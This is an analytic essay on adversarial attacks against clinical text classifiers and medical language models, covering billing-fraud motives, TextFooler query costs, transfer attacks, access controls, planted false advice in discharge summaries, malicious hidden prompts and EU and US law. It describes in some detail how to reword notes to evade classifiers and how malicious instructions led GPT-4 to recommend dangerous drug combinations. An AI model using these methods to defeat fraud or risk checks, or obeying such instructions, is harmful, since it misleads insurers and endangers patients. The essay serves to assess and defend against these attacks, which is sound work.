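American doctors and hospitals send insurers claims that list codes for the patient's diagnoses and treatments, and insurers run these claims through automated fraud detectors before paying. Some providers already upcode, meaning they bill for a related but more expensive service than the one they performed. Finlayson and colleagues put medical fraud as a whole at $250 billion a year. They expect that as detectors improve, some billing teams will use adversarial methods to keep upcoding without being flagged.

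*The Evolution of Automated Medical Billing With Artificial Intelligence*, a review, describes software that reads records of visits and looks for mismatches with the billed procedures. Once insurers use such checks, a billing team that wanted to defeat them would have a reason to change the words in the notes as well as the codes. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), points out that every word could be true on its own and the combination could still bring in an unusually high payment. Fraud of that kind would be harder to prove than a false code.

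Someone might attack a clinical classifier for reasons other than greed. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller, but an insurer's risk model would block the prescription. The doctor might type in phrases known to lower the risk score.

A weak point in the argument is that ordinary fraud is easier. Anyone willing to cheat can enter a false code without knowing any machine learning. Adversarial wording becomes worthwhile only when insurers catch the simple methods often enough, or when a provider wants to stay within the letter of the rules. *Adversarial Ontology* (2026), which catalogues possible attacks on medical coding, acknowledges that nobody has measured how the rewards compare with those of conventional cybercrime.

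The motive also depends on who uses the classifier's output. An insurer and a doctor may want opposite results from a payment classifier. A hospital that predicts readmission to plan its own follow-up care gains nothing by fooling the classifier, and neither do its staff. Much of the laboratory work on clinical notes covers tasks that offer little motive for an attack, such as predicting readmission or sorting notes by specialty. The attack on ICD-9 codes is an exception because hospitals use these codes to claim payment.

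Wang and colleagues justify their defence, MATCH, on the grounds that clinical summaries often come from an outside firm's dictation system, which they consider easier to attack than the hospital's other data. They give no example of a firm that altered a summary. An intruder who broke into the firm's system could alter one, but might find it more profitable to steal the records.

### What people already do to suit an algorithm

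The clearest documented case involves billing codes. According to Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, the website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity because insurers were likely to refuse the claim. It recommended billing for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Both versions of the claim are true, but the insurer is more likely to pay the second. This is close to an adversarial example, although people found it through refused claims and not by querying a model. Finlayson called the gaming of billing systems "proto-adversarial attacks" in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019).

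Other documented cases are plain falsehoods. The review *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020* describes a provider who billed a consultation before a vasectomy at the highest of five complexity levels, although the record contained no blood pressure, pulse or weight and supported the lowest level at best. In another case, a nurse billed for an office visit when the patient had only received a tetanus booster, and the coding listed back pain that the patient denied having. Neither case required careful wording, and a reader could spot the problem by comparing the bill with the record.

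Software can also change medical records without anyone planning an attack. *Adversarial Ontology* reports that AI coding assistants raised the billed level of visits by 8 to 13 percentage points, and that AI documentation tools inflated recorded symptom levels by an estimated 30% to 51%. The first figure could include legitimate corrections, since doctors sometimes bill for less than they did. Neither figure shows that anyone chose words to fool a classifier. But if a vendor adjusted such a tool to increase payments, it could learn from thousands of claims which phrases lead to the highest payments, even if no doctor intended to deceive anyone.

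The best-known clinical example of word substitution is hypothetical. Finlayson and colleagues show a note in which replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence" changes an imaginary model's rating of the patient's risk of opioid abuse from high to low. Their own experiments in 2018 used only medical images. Alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence are also not exact synonyms, because psychiatrists long treated them as separate diagnoses.

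In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. Since then, the word-substitution experiments on medical text have all been laboratory tests. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks do not happen, because a successful one would leave an ordinary-looking note and a paid insurance claim.

### How many queries would an attack take?

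The table shows the average number of queries TextFooler made per text when Jin and colleagues used it against BERT. The last two columns convert that number into the time an attacker would need at one query per second and with a limit of 100 queries per day.

| Texts | Average words | Queries | One per second | 100 per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 20 | 166 | 3 minutes | 2 days |
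| News topics | 43 | 357 | 6 minutes | 4 days |
| Restaurant and business reviews | 152 | 827 | 14 minutes | 8 days |
| Film reviews, full length | 215 | 1,134 | 19 minutes | 11 days |
| Real and fake news | 885 | 4,403 | 73 minutes | 44 days |

The longer texts took about five queries per word. At that rate, a 1,400-word discharge summary would need about 7,000 queries. TextFooler's attack on patient notes, which were closer in length to the full film reviews, took about 1,200 queries per note.

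Someone with unrestricted access to the classifier could easily make this many queries, but for someone outside an insurance company it would be nearly prohibitive. Each query would require submitting a claim and might take days to answer, and the answer would usually be a payment or a refusal with no confidence score. At one answer a day, 1,134 queries would take more than three years.

The attacker also has to start the search again for every note, because the words that fool the classifier in one text may have no effect in another. Altering 1,000 notes of 215 words would take more than a million queries. A backdoor planted in training avoids this repeated searching, since one trigger works in every note, but it requires control over the training.

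A large billing company could compare the wording of thousands of paid and refused claims and look for phrases that are more common in the paid ones. This method is slower and would not find the best replacement for a particular note, but it suits a billing company better because it needs no special access and would not be affected by the query limits that stop TextFooler. The Endocrine Society's advice suggests that people already work out by hand which wording gets claims paid.

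### Could an attacker practise on a different model?

An attacker who cannot query the target can build a substitute, attack that, and hope for transfer to the real classifier. In Jin and colleagues' tests, transfer worked poorly on film reviews, where examples made for BERT cost a convolutional network only about five points of accuracy. (The true cost may be slightly higher, because these were reviews that BERT had originally got right, and they were probably easier than average.)

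Transfer was much stronger on short sentence pairs. The table shows the accuracy of each target model in percent.

| Texts | Examples made for | Tested on | Unaltered texts | Transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews | BERT | Convolutional network | 89.2 | 84.1 |
| Full film reviews | BERT | Recurrent network | 89.8 | 85.1 |
| Full film reviews | Recurrent network | BERT | 90.9 | 87.9 |
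| Sentence pairs | BERT | ESIM (a recurrent model) | 86.5 | 54.6 |
| Sentence pairs | ESIM | BERT | 89.4 | 59.3 |

Human judges gave 15% of the sentence pairs a different label after the attack, so some of the loss on those pairs comes from altered meaning. A short form that a patient fills in may still be more exposed to transferred examples than a long discharge summary.

These figures are for transfer between different kinds of model. An attacker who knew that a hospital had fine-tuned Bio-ClinicalBERT could download the same pretrained model and fine-tune it on similar notes. The two classifiers would then share a vocabulary and initial weights, so adversarial examples would probably transfer better between them than between BERT and a convolutional network. Jin and colleagues did not test such a pair. Finlayson and colleagues (2018) make the same argument about medical images, where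 most successful systems start from one of a few public models.

The success rate an attacker needs depends on the goal. A fraudster with thousands of claims could profit from a method that works 5% of the time, if the failures do not attract attention. Someone who wants to change the classifier's output for one particular patient would need a much higher success rate.

### What would access controls change?

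In many set-ups, a hospital classifier scores a note once, when a staff member files it. To run TextFooler through such a system, an attacker would have to file more than a thousand versions of the same note under their own name. This would be obvious in a log, and a limit of a few scores per patient per day would stop the attack.

Hiding the confidence score would also stop TextFooler, but not the attack in *TextDecepter*, which needs only the label. Doctors would lose useful information, though, because a patient with a 51% risk and one with a 95% risk might both appear as "high risk". Showing a few broad risk bands would be a compromise.

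Neither measure helps if the attacker has a copy of the model. A BERT classifier runs on an ordinary computer, so a vendor employee, or a customer whose licence includes the model file, could attack it privately for as long as necessary. Publishing a fine-tuned model lets anyone do this, and also allows white-box attacks.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest a different safeguard for the period between writing and classification. The system would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, as soon as it captured the data. Investigators could later compare it with the hash of what the algorithm received. This would expose an intruder who edited a finished summary. It would not expose the people with the best-documented motive, doctors and billing clerks, if they chose the wording before the system recorded it.

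Connecting different record systems makes such checks harder. According to the 2018 paper, five vendors held about half of the American market for health records and hundreds of others held the rest, and they had no shared way to authenticate a message or confirm that nobody had changed it.

### When a large language model reads the note

It is hard to say how many hospitals still run BERT classifiers in 2026, because vendors and hospitals seldom publish which model a product uses. Researchers do still use BERT, including in several of the 2026 experiments described earlier. It remains a sensible choice for assigning fixed labels to large numbers of notes, since it is cheap to run and the text can stay on the hospital's own computers. Large language models now do work that BERT was never suited to, such as drafting summaries and answering patients' questions, and they can also do much of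 the classification. European regulators still plan for both kinds of model, and their new list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems has separate entries for machine learning that processes text and for generative AI.

Replacing BERT with a larger model makes an attack easier for anyone who can edit a note. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, in which researchers added one false recommendation to real discharge summaries from the MIMIC database. One summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. The researchers also tested the models on health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by doctors.

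Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives the results. The models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall, almost 47% of those in hospital notes and 9% of those from Reddit. OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible, while others accepted up to 63.6%. A prompt in which a "senior clinician" endorsed the advice made agreement more likely. (Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai mentions nine models and over a million prompts, while *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.)

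Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes that the models respond more to how a claim is written than to whether it is correct. The gap between 47% and 9% supports this less than it seems to, because the two kinds of text contained different claims. A model may reject a common internet myth because its training data contain many corrections of it, and accept an invented recommendation because nobody has refuted it. Testing the same false claims in both kinds of text would separate the two explanations.

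Planting a falsehood changes what the note says, so unlike word substitution it does not produce an adversarial example, and a careful doctor could catch the error. But it is much easier than word substitution because the attacker needs no queries, confidence scores or knowledge of the model, and the same sentence may work against many models. Adding the cold milk advice to a note might slightly change the score from a BERT classifier that predicts readmission, but the classifier could not repeat the advice to a patient.

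A vendor that controls a language model's hidden instructions can do even more damage, and access controls on patient notes would not prevent it. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, malicious instructions reduced the share of patients for whom GPT-4 recommended a vaccine from 100% to 4% and raised the share for whom it recommended a dangerous combination of drugs from 0.5% to 81%.

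### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act deals with adversarial examples directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. They must also have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err. The article also requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people, which could cover the abbreviations and typing errors in ordinary notes.

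Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy under attack and names no test, leaving the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Makers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not explicitly require them to declare its accuracy under attack. A maker could therefore report 95% accuracy on clean notes and describe its defences only in general terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

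The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an intruder at a dictation firm, but does not easily fit a doctor or a billing clerk, because the hospital has authorised them to write in the record. A court might decide that nobody authorised them to manipulate the classifier, but whether the wording covers them, the most likely attackers, is open to argument.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. A classifier that supports diagnosis would probably belong to the second group, while one that only files notes might belong to neither.

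Systems already in service before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The exemption could last a long time, because hospitals replace software slowly. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2018 that most American hospitals in 2013 still used a disease coding system published in 1978. A private hospital could install a BERT classifier in early 2028 and run it for years without meeting Article 15.

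The rules for medical devices may change again before then. The 2026 regulation lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes that a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the primary framework for medical AI.

American law is less specific about this kind of attack. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in 2023, requires makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to show regulators how they will find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but it does not mention adversarial examples.
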